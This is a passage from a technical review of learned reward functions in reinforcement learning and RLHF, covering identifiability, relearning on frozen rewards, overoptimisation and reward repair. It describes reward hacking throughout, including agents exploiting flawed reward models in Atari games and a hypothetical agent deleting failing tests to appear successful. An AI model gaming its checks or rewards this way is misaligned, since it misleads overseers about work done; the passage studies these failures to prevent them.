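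Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly when two experts are enough, for rewards that depend on the state and the action. One expert's behaviour fixes the reward except for an unknown potential for each state. Two experts therefore leave two unknowns per state, and the two resulting rewards must agree for every state and action. This gives a set of linear equations. Let T₁ and T₂ be the matrices of transition probabilities for one action in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ the experts' discount factors, and I the identity matrix. Put I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, and stack the results for all the actions. The experts determine the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if the whole matrix has rank

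2 × (number of states) − 1

The experts may also share an environment and differ only in patience. In the three-state example, an impatient expert with a discount factor of 0.5 would usually take the direct route, which would rule out the shaped reward. For this to work in general, the available actions must differ enough in where they lead.

Some rewards can't be identified from behaviour, however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or a stock market. Somebody may love sunny days, but they can't bring about more of them, so their behaviour won't show it. This gap is harmless until an agent gains some control over the weather, because it wouldn't know which weather people prefer.

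The rank condition also assumes perfect knowledge of how the experts behave. With finite data, two environments can satisfy it and still be too similar to help. If X is 51% likely in the second environment, the true average there is 0.51, and a learner that estimates it at 0.50 will infer that X and Y are both worth 0.5. If X were 90% likely, the same error of 0.01 would change the inferred rewards by only about 0.01.

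Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a more extreme case, in which the rank condition holds but the exact opposite of the true reward makes both experts look nearly optimal. They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle between the sets of reward changes that each environment hides. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, a policy trained on it in *any* environment loses at most

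ε̂ / (c × sin²(θ₂ / 2))

where θ₂ is the second smallest of these angles (the smallest is always zero) and c is a constant that depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. So for transfer from one expert the new environment should be similar to the old one, whereas for transfer from two experts their environments should be as different as possible.

In experiments on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learned rewards transferred better when the wind was stronger, because stronger wind made the two environments differ more. But the theoretical guarantee is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a typical amount of randomness in the experts' choices, the bound includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bound covers the worst case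 and that its constants might be improved.

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the expert. Their method first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the initial cycling, the guaranteed loss in the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. Halving this guaranteed loss therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, rather than the four times as many required under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee. An environment outside the set may add a loss that no amount of data removes, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments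 reveal.

The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, when rewards learned from 100 demonstrations were tested in 1,000 new environments. In one experiment the ten training environments were about equally different from one another, and in the other some were near-duplicates and some were very unusual.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Choose environments actively after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
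| Use each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learn a reward in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copy the expert's behaviour in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helped most when the environments differed unevenly. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than behaviour copied from the expert there. This is strong evidence against the idea that learned rewards inherently transfer better than policies. The learned reward transferred better only when the learner saw the expert in several environments.

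In a set of 100 mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that its reward was the same on all the other squares. All these environments were small, with at most 49 states, and the simulated experts were optimising a reward of the assumed form.

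### A reward that recognises the wrong thing

The theorems describe what the data leave undetermined, but training still produces one particular reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined a network that had learned a reward in a small grid. An agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the network on images of the grid before and after each step, labeled with the true reward, which is much better information than human judges would provide.

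The network learned to output about 1 when no goal block was visible. In training, this was nearly the same as the true rule, because the agent covers the goal block on reaching it. The researchers then tested the network on images that could never occur in training. When they deleted the goal, the network output nearly 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, it output nearly 0, although the agent had just reached the first. With many goals, it output a large negative number.

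In a grid with two goals, new policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 when the agent was on a goal and slightly less when it was not, and that small difference was enough to train the policies. Michaud and colleagues describe, but did not test, an environment in which the learned reward would fail. Touching a certain object there removes every goal, and an agent trained on the learned reward would head straight for the object and earn no true reward.

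They found something similar in the video game Seaquest, where the reward network relied mainly on the score shown on the screen. Its output became much noisier when they removed the score. A policy trained on the learned reward without the score display still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746. So finding that a reward depends on the wrong feature is good evidence that it doesn't represent what people want, but it doesn't show that the reward will train a bad policy in a given new environment.

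### New prompts, tools and tasks

Most of these theorems have little bearing on a chat assistant that writes one response, because there are no dynamics to change. A new environment here means new prompts, which are states that did not appear in training. Skalse and colleagues remark that if the new environment has very different reachable states, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward there mostly reflects the preferences built into the learning algorithm. For a reward model, much of this built-in preference comes from the pretrained language model. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether it accurately scores responses to an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

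An agent that runs commands and uses tools is closer to the robot. Suppose judges approve of commands that overwrite files because the agent works on a system that keeps backups. A reward model that scores the command will approve of it equally on a system without backups. The judges' values haven't changed, but the score reflects both those values and the fact that the training system kept backups.

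Developers can avoid much of this by showing judges what happened in each run. A judge who compares a run that ended in X with one that ended in Y will prefer X, which resolves the ambiguity left by the expert's choices. Unlimited noisy comparisons of complete runs determine the reward up to potential shaping, except at steps that no run could reach. Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies under all dynamics as long as the discount factor stays the same. The impossibility theorem for new dynamics is therefore a much weaker argument against comparing finished runs than against inferring rewards from demonstrations or scoring actions before their results are known.

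New tools raise the problem of unreachable steps again, because they let an agent do things that no judge has seen. For example, an agent that gains access to a company's test suite could delete the failing tests. If the reward model had learned to treat the absence of error messages as success, it would score the deletion highly, just as the network in the grid would reward removing every goal.

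Long conversations create a different problem, because a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common zero point. Suppose the best reply to a medical question scores 0 and the best reply to a request for a poem scores 3. This difference is harmless if the assistant can't influence which prompt comes next, but in a conversation it can. Suppose a careful answer to a worried user scores 0 and leads to another medical question, while a joke scores −0.5 and leads to a request for a poem. Over two turns, the total is 0 + 0 = 0 for the careful answer and −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 for the joke. An assistant trained on the total would learn to change the subject, even though the reward model ranked the replies to each prompt correctly. Subtracting the average score for each prompt would remove this incentive, but it would also remove from the scores any real difference in how much good the two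 conversations do.

The positive results suggest varying the environment when collecting data. A developer can change the odds that a tool fails, remove the backups, or switch off a feature the agent relies on, and then ask the same judges about the results. Making these changes often takes little effort compared with the judging, which is the situation Villin and colleagues have in mind. But nobody can list every state of a language model's environment to check a rank condition. Villin and colleagues suggest applying their method to a neural network by treating everything except its last layer as fixed, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the features the network computes. Reward models built from language models usually have this form already, but the method has been tried only on small environments.

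## Training a new policy on a frozen reward

A learned reward can fail even when the environment and the judges stay the same. To test for this, researchers freeze the reward model, set aside the policy that trained alongside it, and use the frozen model to train a new policy from scratch. They then measure how much true reward the new policy earns. McKinney and colleagues call the original policy the *sampler*, because judges compared samples of its behaviour, and the new one the *relearner*. The test requires knowing the true reward, so researchers mostly run it on simulated tasks, where a program does the judging.

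A good sampler is weak evidence of a good reward because the two change together. The sampler acts, judges compare clips of its behaviour, the researchers refit the reward model, and the sampler trains on the new scores. Each version of the reward only has to improve the sampler's behaviour at that stage.

Suppose a simulated robot can lie down, stand or run, and the true rewards for these are 0, 5 and 10 per step. From the first comparisons, the reward model learns that standing is better than lying down, so the original policy learns to stand. Nearly all the later comparisons are between standing and running. As the reward model trains on those, its score for lying down drifts up to 12. This doesn't affect the original policy, which no longer lies down, and the reward model still predicts the recent comparisons correctly. But a new policy trained on the frozen reward starts on the floor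 and stays there, because it gets 12 per step for lying down. The final reward doesn't describe the task, although the sequence of rewards during training led the original policy to do it well.

### Loopholes in Atari games

The test goes back at least to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018), which trained agents on nine games using demonstrations and comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. It then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent.

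New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward model was still being fitted, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward model's scores kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. When the agent and the reward model were trained together, such behaviour soon appeared in the clips, the judge marked it down, and the next version of the reward model corrected the mistake. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only after feedback had stopped.

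### Better samplers, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues investigated why relearning fails. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged runner earns reward for moving forwards and loses a little for large movements. They always collected 2,000 comparisons in 50 batches, but varied how long the sampler trained between batches, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

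Samplers with more training earned more true reward, but relearners trained on the resulting rewards earned less. A researcher who compared settings only by how well the samplers performed would have picked the one that produced the worst rewards for training new policies.

The proposed explanation is that the comparisons mostly showed good behaviour. Suppose the sampler needs 800,000 steps to run well. If it trains for 1 million steps in total, it reaches that point after 40 of the 50 batches, so about 1,600 comparisons show it still learning. If it trains for 8 million, it reaches that point after five batches, so only about 200 comparisons show it still learning. The datasets roughly fit this pattern, with clips concentrated at high true reward for the largest total and spread across the whole range for the smallest. A reward model fitted to clips with mostly high reward may distinguish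 good running from excellent running but be a poor guide for training a policy that can't run at all.

This remains a hypothesis, because McKinney and colleagues did not test it by rebalancing the comparisons while keeping the sampler's training the same. The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner. Longer training there moved the learned reward further from the true one, by a measure that ignores potential shaping and scale, but the relearners did no worse. So a reward can get worse and still pass the test, at least when the task is so easy that many rewards lead to the same behaviour.

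### Averaging several rewards

A second grid made the failures easier to see. It had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so few comparisons involved the outer room. Across 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, earning close to nothing. The networks had given high scores to a few squares in the outer room that no comparison supported, and the relearners went to those squares.

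McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks on random resamples of the comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same as before, so evaluating them alone would have missed the improvement.

A simplified calculation shows why averaging is so effective. Suppose each square in the inner room scores 10, and a network gives 200 unfamiliar squares random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4.

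| Reward used | Chance that some unfamiliar square scores above 10 |
|---|---|
| One network | 71% |
| Average of five with independent errors | About 2 in a million |
| Average of five that share half the variance of their errors | 12% |

The last row is more realistic for language models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces exploitation when each model is unbiased. It adds that developers often fine-tune all the reward models from one base model, so they may share mistakes that averaging can't remove. Eisenstein and colleagues found one such mistake, a bias towards long summaries, in all five of their reward models.

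Averaging also makes scores in the outer room less extreme, which is enough to keep the relearner in the inner room, but it adds no information about what people want in the outer one. If the outer room had contained something people valued more than anything in the inner room, the averaged reward would probably have hidden it, and the relearner would still have matched its sampler. Passing the test is therefore evidence that a reward gives usable guidance from a new start, but only weak evidence that it tracks people's values in situations they were never asked about.

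### One reward, several language models

The test is fairer with chat assistants, because a new policy starts from a model that already writes fluently. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same frozen reward models to train four different language models. The table shows the change in each language model's average score on 20 benchmarks, with the change in its coding score in brackets.

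| Policy trained | InternLM2-Reward-20B | Skywork-Reward-27B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | +1.6 (−0.2) | +1.9 (−0.1) | +6.7 (+5.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.3 (−12.1) | +2.1 (−4.4) | +9.0 (+1.5) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.2 (−5.2) | +2.9 (−1.0) | +6.0 (+1.9) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.8 (−0.8) | +2.2 (−2.6) | +6.0 (+2.4) |

The first two are conventional reward models. Both raised every policy's average score, so they were useful for more than one policy. But both also lowered every policy's coding score, and under the same reward the drop ranged from almost nothing to 12 points, depending on the policy.

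POLAR-7B, which Dou and colleagues developed, did better throughout. It scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt, so part of the guidance comes from the references. Copying the references directly worked much less well, which suggests that the reward model also contributed something. But because POLAR-7B needs a good answer before it can score another one, it is a less complete account of what people value than a conventional reward model is supposed to be.

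Other results are less encouraging. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models built from the same line of models as the policy and trained on similar prompts mostly raised that average to about 60, even when their own benchmark scores differed widely. Scores were significantly lower when the reward model was built from a different starting point, such as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, and some of the reward models that scored best on the benchmark hardly improved the policy. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning also did worse.

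A reward model and a policy don't strictly need to share a starting model, since Skywork-Reward-27B is built on Google's Gemma and still improved policies from three other families. The two experiments used different policies, prompts and benchmarks, so it is hard to say why the mismatch mattered so much more in one of them.

### A false reward or a flat one

A new policy can also fail to learn from a reward that ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the reward barely separates the answers that the policy is likely to write. They measure this separation by the variance V of the reward over the starting policy's own answers. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

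V^(−1/3)

For example, suppose answers are poor, fair or excellent. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers correctly.

| The starting policy writes | Variance with scores 0, 0.01, 1 | Variance with scores 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor and fair answers equally often | 0.000025 | 0.0625 |
| Fair and excellent answers equally often | 0.245 | 0.0625 |

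For the weaker policy, the minimum training time is about 14 times as long with the first reward model as with the second. For the stronger policy, the first has the higher variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the better choice of reward model can depend on the starting policy, and they found the same when training several small language models with four public reward models.

In another experiment, researchers treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained a policy on it directly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, this raised the true reward more slowly than training on a less accurate substitute with higher variance. So even the true reward could look bad in a retraining test that stops too early, and failing such a test doesn't by itself show that a reward misrepresents what people want.

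Researchers can often tell whether a learned reward is wrong or too flat to learn from by watching it during retraining. If the learned reward climbs while the true reward falls, as in the Atari games, it is wrong about the behaviour the policy has found. If neither moves, the learned reward may just be too flat for that policy. In the two-room grid, McKinney and colleagues calculated the relearner's policy directly from the reward instead of training it, so slow learning can't explain the failures. The cause in HalfCheetah is less certain, because crowded comparisons could make a reward either wrong or too flat for a policy early in training.

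### Repairing the reward

If poor coverage causes the failures, more comparisons in the right places should fix them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method for correcting a reward written by a person, such as the average speed of traffic on a motorway. A policy that controlled some of the cars maximised average speed by blocking the slip road so that no other cars could join. The method trains a policy on the current reward, has a simulated judge compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. It then repeats these steps with the corrected reward.

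When the written reward ranks two runs wrongly, a correction can raise the better run's score or lower the worse run's. The method favours lowering, because overly high scores draw a policy toward bad behaviour. Without this preference, the corrected reward sometimes scored the reference policy's own mistakes too highly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran the test that McKinney and colleagues had proposed. New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable performance in controlling traffic, setting pandemic lockdown rules and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. With longer training than in the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The researchers recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies in the repair.

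That is sensible advice, but it's a strange condition to attach to a description of a task, because what is good for a patient doesn't depend on how long a policy has been trained. The longer training presumably led the policy to treatments that the comparisons had not covered, so the repaired reward was reliable only for policies trained for about as long as the earlier ones. The experiment used simulated judges and three random seeds per task. Each reward also began as a human-written formula, which may have helped it stay reliable when a new policy was trained on it.

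*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports on four rounds of training with a language model of 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote answers to 1,000 prompts, a much larger reward model judged them in place of humans, and a small reward model trained on the resulting comparisons. In some versions, the policy restarted from the original model each round, so every round after the first was a kind of retraining test. Restarting proved robust, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from flaws they had exploited early on.

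Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from every round helped most. This is consistent with the coverage explanation, since a restarted policy needs a reward that is accurate for early answers as well as late ones. Some exploitation remained after four rounds in every setup the researchers tried.

### Is it still a reward?

McKinney and colleagues regard a reward that fails this test as only a training aid. The natural reply is that the data were at fault and can be fixed. The experiments mostly support this as a claim about the method. Continued feedback closed the loopholes in Atari, and pooled comparisons made rewards more accurate across rounds. Nothing suggests that comparisons cannot produce a reward that trains new policies.

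But a developer who says that a reward model represents human values is describing the model as it stands, and being repairable doesn't make it accurate. Repair also requires someone to find the gaps. In these experiments, a policy found them by exploiting them, and a judge who could see the true outcome flagged them. The resulting reward has been tested only against the policies that people have tried so far. How reliable it remains as a policy moves further from the reward's training data is a separate problem.

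McKinney and colleagues' conclusion is most convincing when the new policy differs from the sampler only in its random seed. That is about the smallest change possible, so a reward that fails under it is unlikely to transfer to new situations. The conclusion is less convincing when the reward is merely flat, or when the new policy starts outside the range the developer intends for the reward. A developer can report that range, including how long a policy may train on the reward.

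The findings on language models suggest the range may be narrow. Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the data and training method behind the reward model with the highest benchmark score and fit a new reward model to suit their own policy, rather than simply download the existing one. Munos and colleagues likewise expect each round of training to require relearning the reward model completely. On this approach, developers keep the comparisons as the lasting record of what people prefer and fit a new reward model to them for each policy they train.

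## Rewards under a policy that moves away from its data

Training changes what a policy writes. If developers leave the reward model as it is, its scores may become less accurate, because it now scores answers unlike those the judges compared. If they refit it to comparisons of the new answers, they may get a different function. The term "reward drift" is clearer if it covers only refitting, because the reward itself doesn't change otherwise. Under a fixed reward model, the usual term is *overoptimisation*, which means that the policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers, as a person would judge it, levels off or falls.

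For example, suppose judges like answers of 200 or 300 words and dislike shorter and longer ones. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and a company collects unlimited comparisons of its starting policy's answers. But the company's reward model can only compute a reward by multiplying an answer's length by a constant. The constant that best fits the comparisons is 0.31 per hundred words, and the company trains a policy on that reward with a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

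| Length | Judges' score | Reward model's score | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0.31 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 200 words | 1 | 0.63 | 45% | 1.6% |
| 300 words | 1 | 0.94 | 5% | 4.1% |
| 400 words | 0 | 1.26 | 5% | 94.3% |

The policy's average score from the reward model rose from 0.53 to 1.23 during training, while its score from the judges fell from 0.50 to 0.06. When the judges preferred one of two answers from the starting policy, the reward model agreed with them about 90% of the time. For answers from the trained policy, it agreed with their preference less than 0.1% of the time.

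If the company refits the model to comparisons of the trained policy's answers, the best constant becomes −0.67. The reward then favours short answers instead of long ones, although the judges' preferences have not changed.

### When a small error does great harm

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough error on such data guarantees a policy with low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. They call this an *error-regret mismatch*.

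For a task with a single response, the guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the judges' true scores lie between 0 and 1, the reward model's average error on the data is ε, and every possible answer has a probability of at least d in the data. A policy that maximises the learned reward picks an answer whose learned score is at least as high as that of the truly best answer. If the pick is really worse, the errors on these two answers must add up to at least the true gap between them. Each of the two errors counts for at least d in the average, so

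regret ≤ ε / d

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word answers, so d, the probability of the rarest answer, is at most 10⁻⁶⁰. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small to measure in practice.

For the negative result to hold, the reward model only has to overrate a bad answer that is rare in the data. Suppose people ask an assistant whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The starting policy gives a careful answer 99.8% of the time and a confident, unfounded "yes" 0.2% of the time. Judges score the careful answer 1 and the "yes" 0, while the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The reward model's average error is only 0.002 × 2 = 0.004, and only one random pair in 250 contains both kinds of answer, so it would probably look excellent when tested on held-out comparisons. But a policy that maximises this reward says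 "yes" every time, which is the worst possible result.

A KL penalty helps here if it is strong enough. The trained policy gives the confident answer 1.5% of the time with β = 0.5, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes, training with this penalty multiplies the starting probabilities by an exponential function of the reward, so the error that matters for the policy is exponentially weighted. In the mushroom example with β = 0.1, the average error is 0.004 on the starting policy's answers and 1.96 on the trained policy's.

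Fluri and colleagues show that such penalties do not remove the mismatch, probably because making an answer rarer reduces its share of the average error much faster than it raises the score needed to make the answer common after training. For example, if β stays at 0.5, but the starting policy gives the confident answer once in a million times and the reward model scores it at 10, the trained policy will give that answer 98% of the time, even though the average error is now only 0.00001.

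A developer can guarantee a limit on how much the average error grows by also limiting the scores. If scores must lie between 0 and 2 and β is 0.5, no answer can become more than e⁴, or about 55, times as common as it was under the starting policy, so the average error can grow at most 55-fold. Unfortunately, the same limit applies to good answers that the starting policy rarely writes. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 485 million, which is too high to offer any protection.

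Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case results. They show that a dangerous reward model can have a low error, not that training tends to produce one. Neural networks usually give similar answers similar scores, so a single absurd exception is less likely than a mistake about a whole style of answer. A policy also learns from the answers it writes, so it may never encounter a fault that it would reach once in a million attempts. But reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so the faults it finds are not a random sample. The theorem is a good reason not to take accuracy on the starting policy's answers as proof that a reward model will guide training well.

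### The best fit for an earlier policy

The mushroom reward was wrong about something its data barely covered, whereas the length reward would have been wrong even with unlimited data on every length. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that this second fault is general. They assume that the model family does not contain the judges' true reward, which they consider the normal case. The standard procedure picks the model in the family that best fits pairs of answers from the starting policy. After the first training step, the policy writes a different mix of answers, which another model in the family generally fits better. More comparisons from the starting policy only bring the learned reward closer to the best fit for that policy's answers, so training may not reach the best policy even with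 unlimited labels and time.

The argument holds only if the reward model is misspecified. If the company's reward model could give each length its own score, it would learn scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0, apart from an added constant, from either policy's comparisons.

The obvious remedy is to ask judges about the new policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one, which reuses the old comparisons but changes how much each of them counts. Let π be the starting policy and π′ the present one. A comparison in which w beats l arises under π with probability

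π(w) × π(l) × (probability that judges prefer w to l)

Under π′ only the first two factors change, because the judges' verdict on two given answers does not depend on which policy wrote them. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the verdict and leaves a weight that a developer can calculate without asking anybody:

weight = π′(w) π′(l) / ( π(w) π(l) )

*Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each old comparison by its weight, so that the average equals the reward model's loss on comparisons from the new policy. In the length example, a comparison between 300 and 400 words gets a weight of about 15, and one between 100 and 200 words gets 0.00005. With unlimited data, the weighted fit gives −0.67 per hundred words, the same result the company would get from new labels.

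The method requires that the starting policy could have written everything the new one writes. This is technically true of language models, which give every text some probability, but the weights can be enormous. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the weighted fit exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

W × ( 4C + c √( 2 log(2/δ) / N ) )

with probability 1 − δ. Here N is the number of comparisons, c is the largest possible loss on one of them, C measures the flexibility of the model family and shrinks as N grows, and W is the largest weight. In the second term, a W of 15 has to be offset by 225 times as many comparisons. For real text the figure is far worse. If a new policy makes each word-piece of a 106-piece answer just 10% more likely, the answer becomes about 24,000 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 600 million.

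### Testing the correction

Ackermann and colleagues tested the correction on a small problem with a known reward. The policy chose a point on a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a tiny network that could not represent them all. Under ordinary training, the policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. When they retrained the reward model with importance weights after every 200,000 samples, without new labels, the policy came close to the best possible one in three rounds.

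They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer short requests. They used an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters as the judge instead of humans. For the corrected versions, they refitted the learned reward after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and language model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two corrected stages | Three corrected stages |
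|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several random seeds, but every row shows a gain, and a similar gain appeared when GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. Computing time rose modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes for one of the models.

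It is much less clear that importance weighting produced these gains. To keep the weights from growing too large, Ackermann and colleagues capped them at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001, so no comparison can have a weight above 1.0023. A pair of answers that the new policy is a billion times less likely to write than the old one still has a weight of 0.98. Most comparisons must therefore have had almost equal weight in training the "corrected" reward model.

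The method also changes the KL penalty. Ordinary training penalises distance from the starting policy throughout, while each corrected stage penalises distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage. In a separate run with one seed, the win rate was 59.6% for ordinary training, 68.6% for two corrected stages, and 67.5% when the penalty's reference point moved but the reward was not refitted. Most of the gain seems to come from letting the policy move further in stages. Weakening the penalty in ordinary training also helped, but less. In another set of runs, strengthening the importance weights by raising the power from 0.001 to 0.03 lowered the win rate from 74.3% to 72.2%.

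The theory and the small test support the claim that a misspecified reward has a different best fit for each policy. But the language-model results can't show how much of the overoptimisation comes from this effect. If moving the reference point while keeping the old reward brings most of the improvement, that reward must still have been fairly reliable some way beyond its training data.

### Adapting to answers that nobody has judged

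A developer can also use the new policy's answers without labelling them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train one network with two outputs. One output is the reward, trained on labelled comparisons from a *source* domain. The other is a critic, trained to distinguish source answers from unlabelled answers in a *target* domain. The network learns internal features that make this distinction as hard as possible. If an English answer and its Korean counterpart end up with similar features, a reward learned from English comparisons should apply to both.

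The theoretical support is a bound on how often the reward model disagrees with the true preferences:

error on target ≤ error on source + (K/2) × distance between the two domains

K is the fastest rate at which the reward can change between similar answers. The distance is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of answers into the other.

But the proof assumes that similar pairs of answers are judged the same way in both domains, and unlabelled answers aren't enough to check this. In the length example, a network could match 100-word answers with 300-word ones and 200-word answers with 400-word ones. The two domains would then look alike, but the reward would still prefer the longer answer in each pair, which is wrong for the new policy. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar shortcut as a limitation of their method. If the source task is to find the vegetable among fruits and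 the target task is to find the fruit among vegetables, the network can match fruits with vegetables and still learn the rule "not fruit".

The method works fairly well when the domains differ mainly in language or style. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% for transfer from formal text to ordinary internet posts. With only ten labelled examples about safety and a large unlabelled set, average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. Transfer from short fragments of student essays to whole essays was harder. The correlation with human marks rose from 0.51 to 0.56, whereas a reward model trained on marked whole essays reached 0.86.

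Wu and Choudhury also tested the method on a policy as it changed during training. They used 227 prompts, some of which only look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. The policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Another language model checked whether each answer complied or refused, so the improvement does not depend on the learned reward's scores.

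That is encouraging, but the task has one simple standard that stays the same as the policy changes. A request to kill a process is as harmless at the end of training as at the start, so matching old answers with new ones preserves the verdicts. Importance weighting is safer because it uses only verdicts that judges gave, but it can't learn about answers missing from the old data, and those are the answers on which the mushroom reward failed.

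### Several rounds of fitting and training

Developers can avoid both sets of assumptions by collecting new comparisons after each round of training. Wolf and colleagues point out that this creates a loop, because the reward model determines the policy and the policy determines the next reward model's data. Borrowing a term from research on predictions that affect what they predict, they call a reward model *performatively stable* if refitting it to the answers of a policy trained on it would return the same model.

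Suppose the company in the length example restarts from the original policy in each round of the loop, trains it with β = 0.1, and refits the reward with unlimited labels. The table shows the reward per hundred words.

| Round | Fitted to the latest comparisons only | Fitted to all comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.01 |

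When the reward is learned from only the latest comparisons, it swings more and more widely. The policy writes almost only 400-word answers, then almost only 100-word ones, and judges dislike both. Pooling the latest comparisons with earlier ones reduces the swings.

A stronger KL penalty also helps the reward converge. With β = 1 and only the latest comparisons, the reward goes from 0.31 to 0.13, then to 0.23, and settles near 0.20. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees such convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. They add that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

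A reward model can converge without being accurate, though. At 0.20 per hundred words, the reward model still ranks 400-word answers first. A company that saw its reward model stop changing might conclude that the model had learned what the judges value, when it had only reached a fit that retraining reproduces.

Munos and colleagues argue that preference models have an advantage in these successive rounds, because a developer can keep the same model between rounds and add new comparisons to it. This is right in the length example, where a preference model would learn that 200 words beat 100 and that 300 beat 400, and learning one result would not change the other.

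But a reward model that could score each length separately would not need relearning either. A policy that moves away from its data can exploit a preference model's mistakes too.

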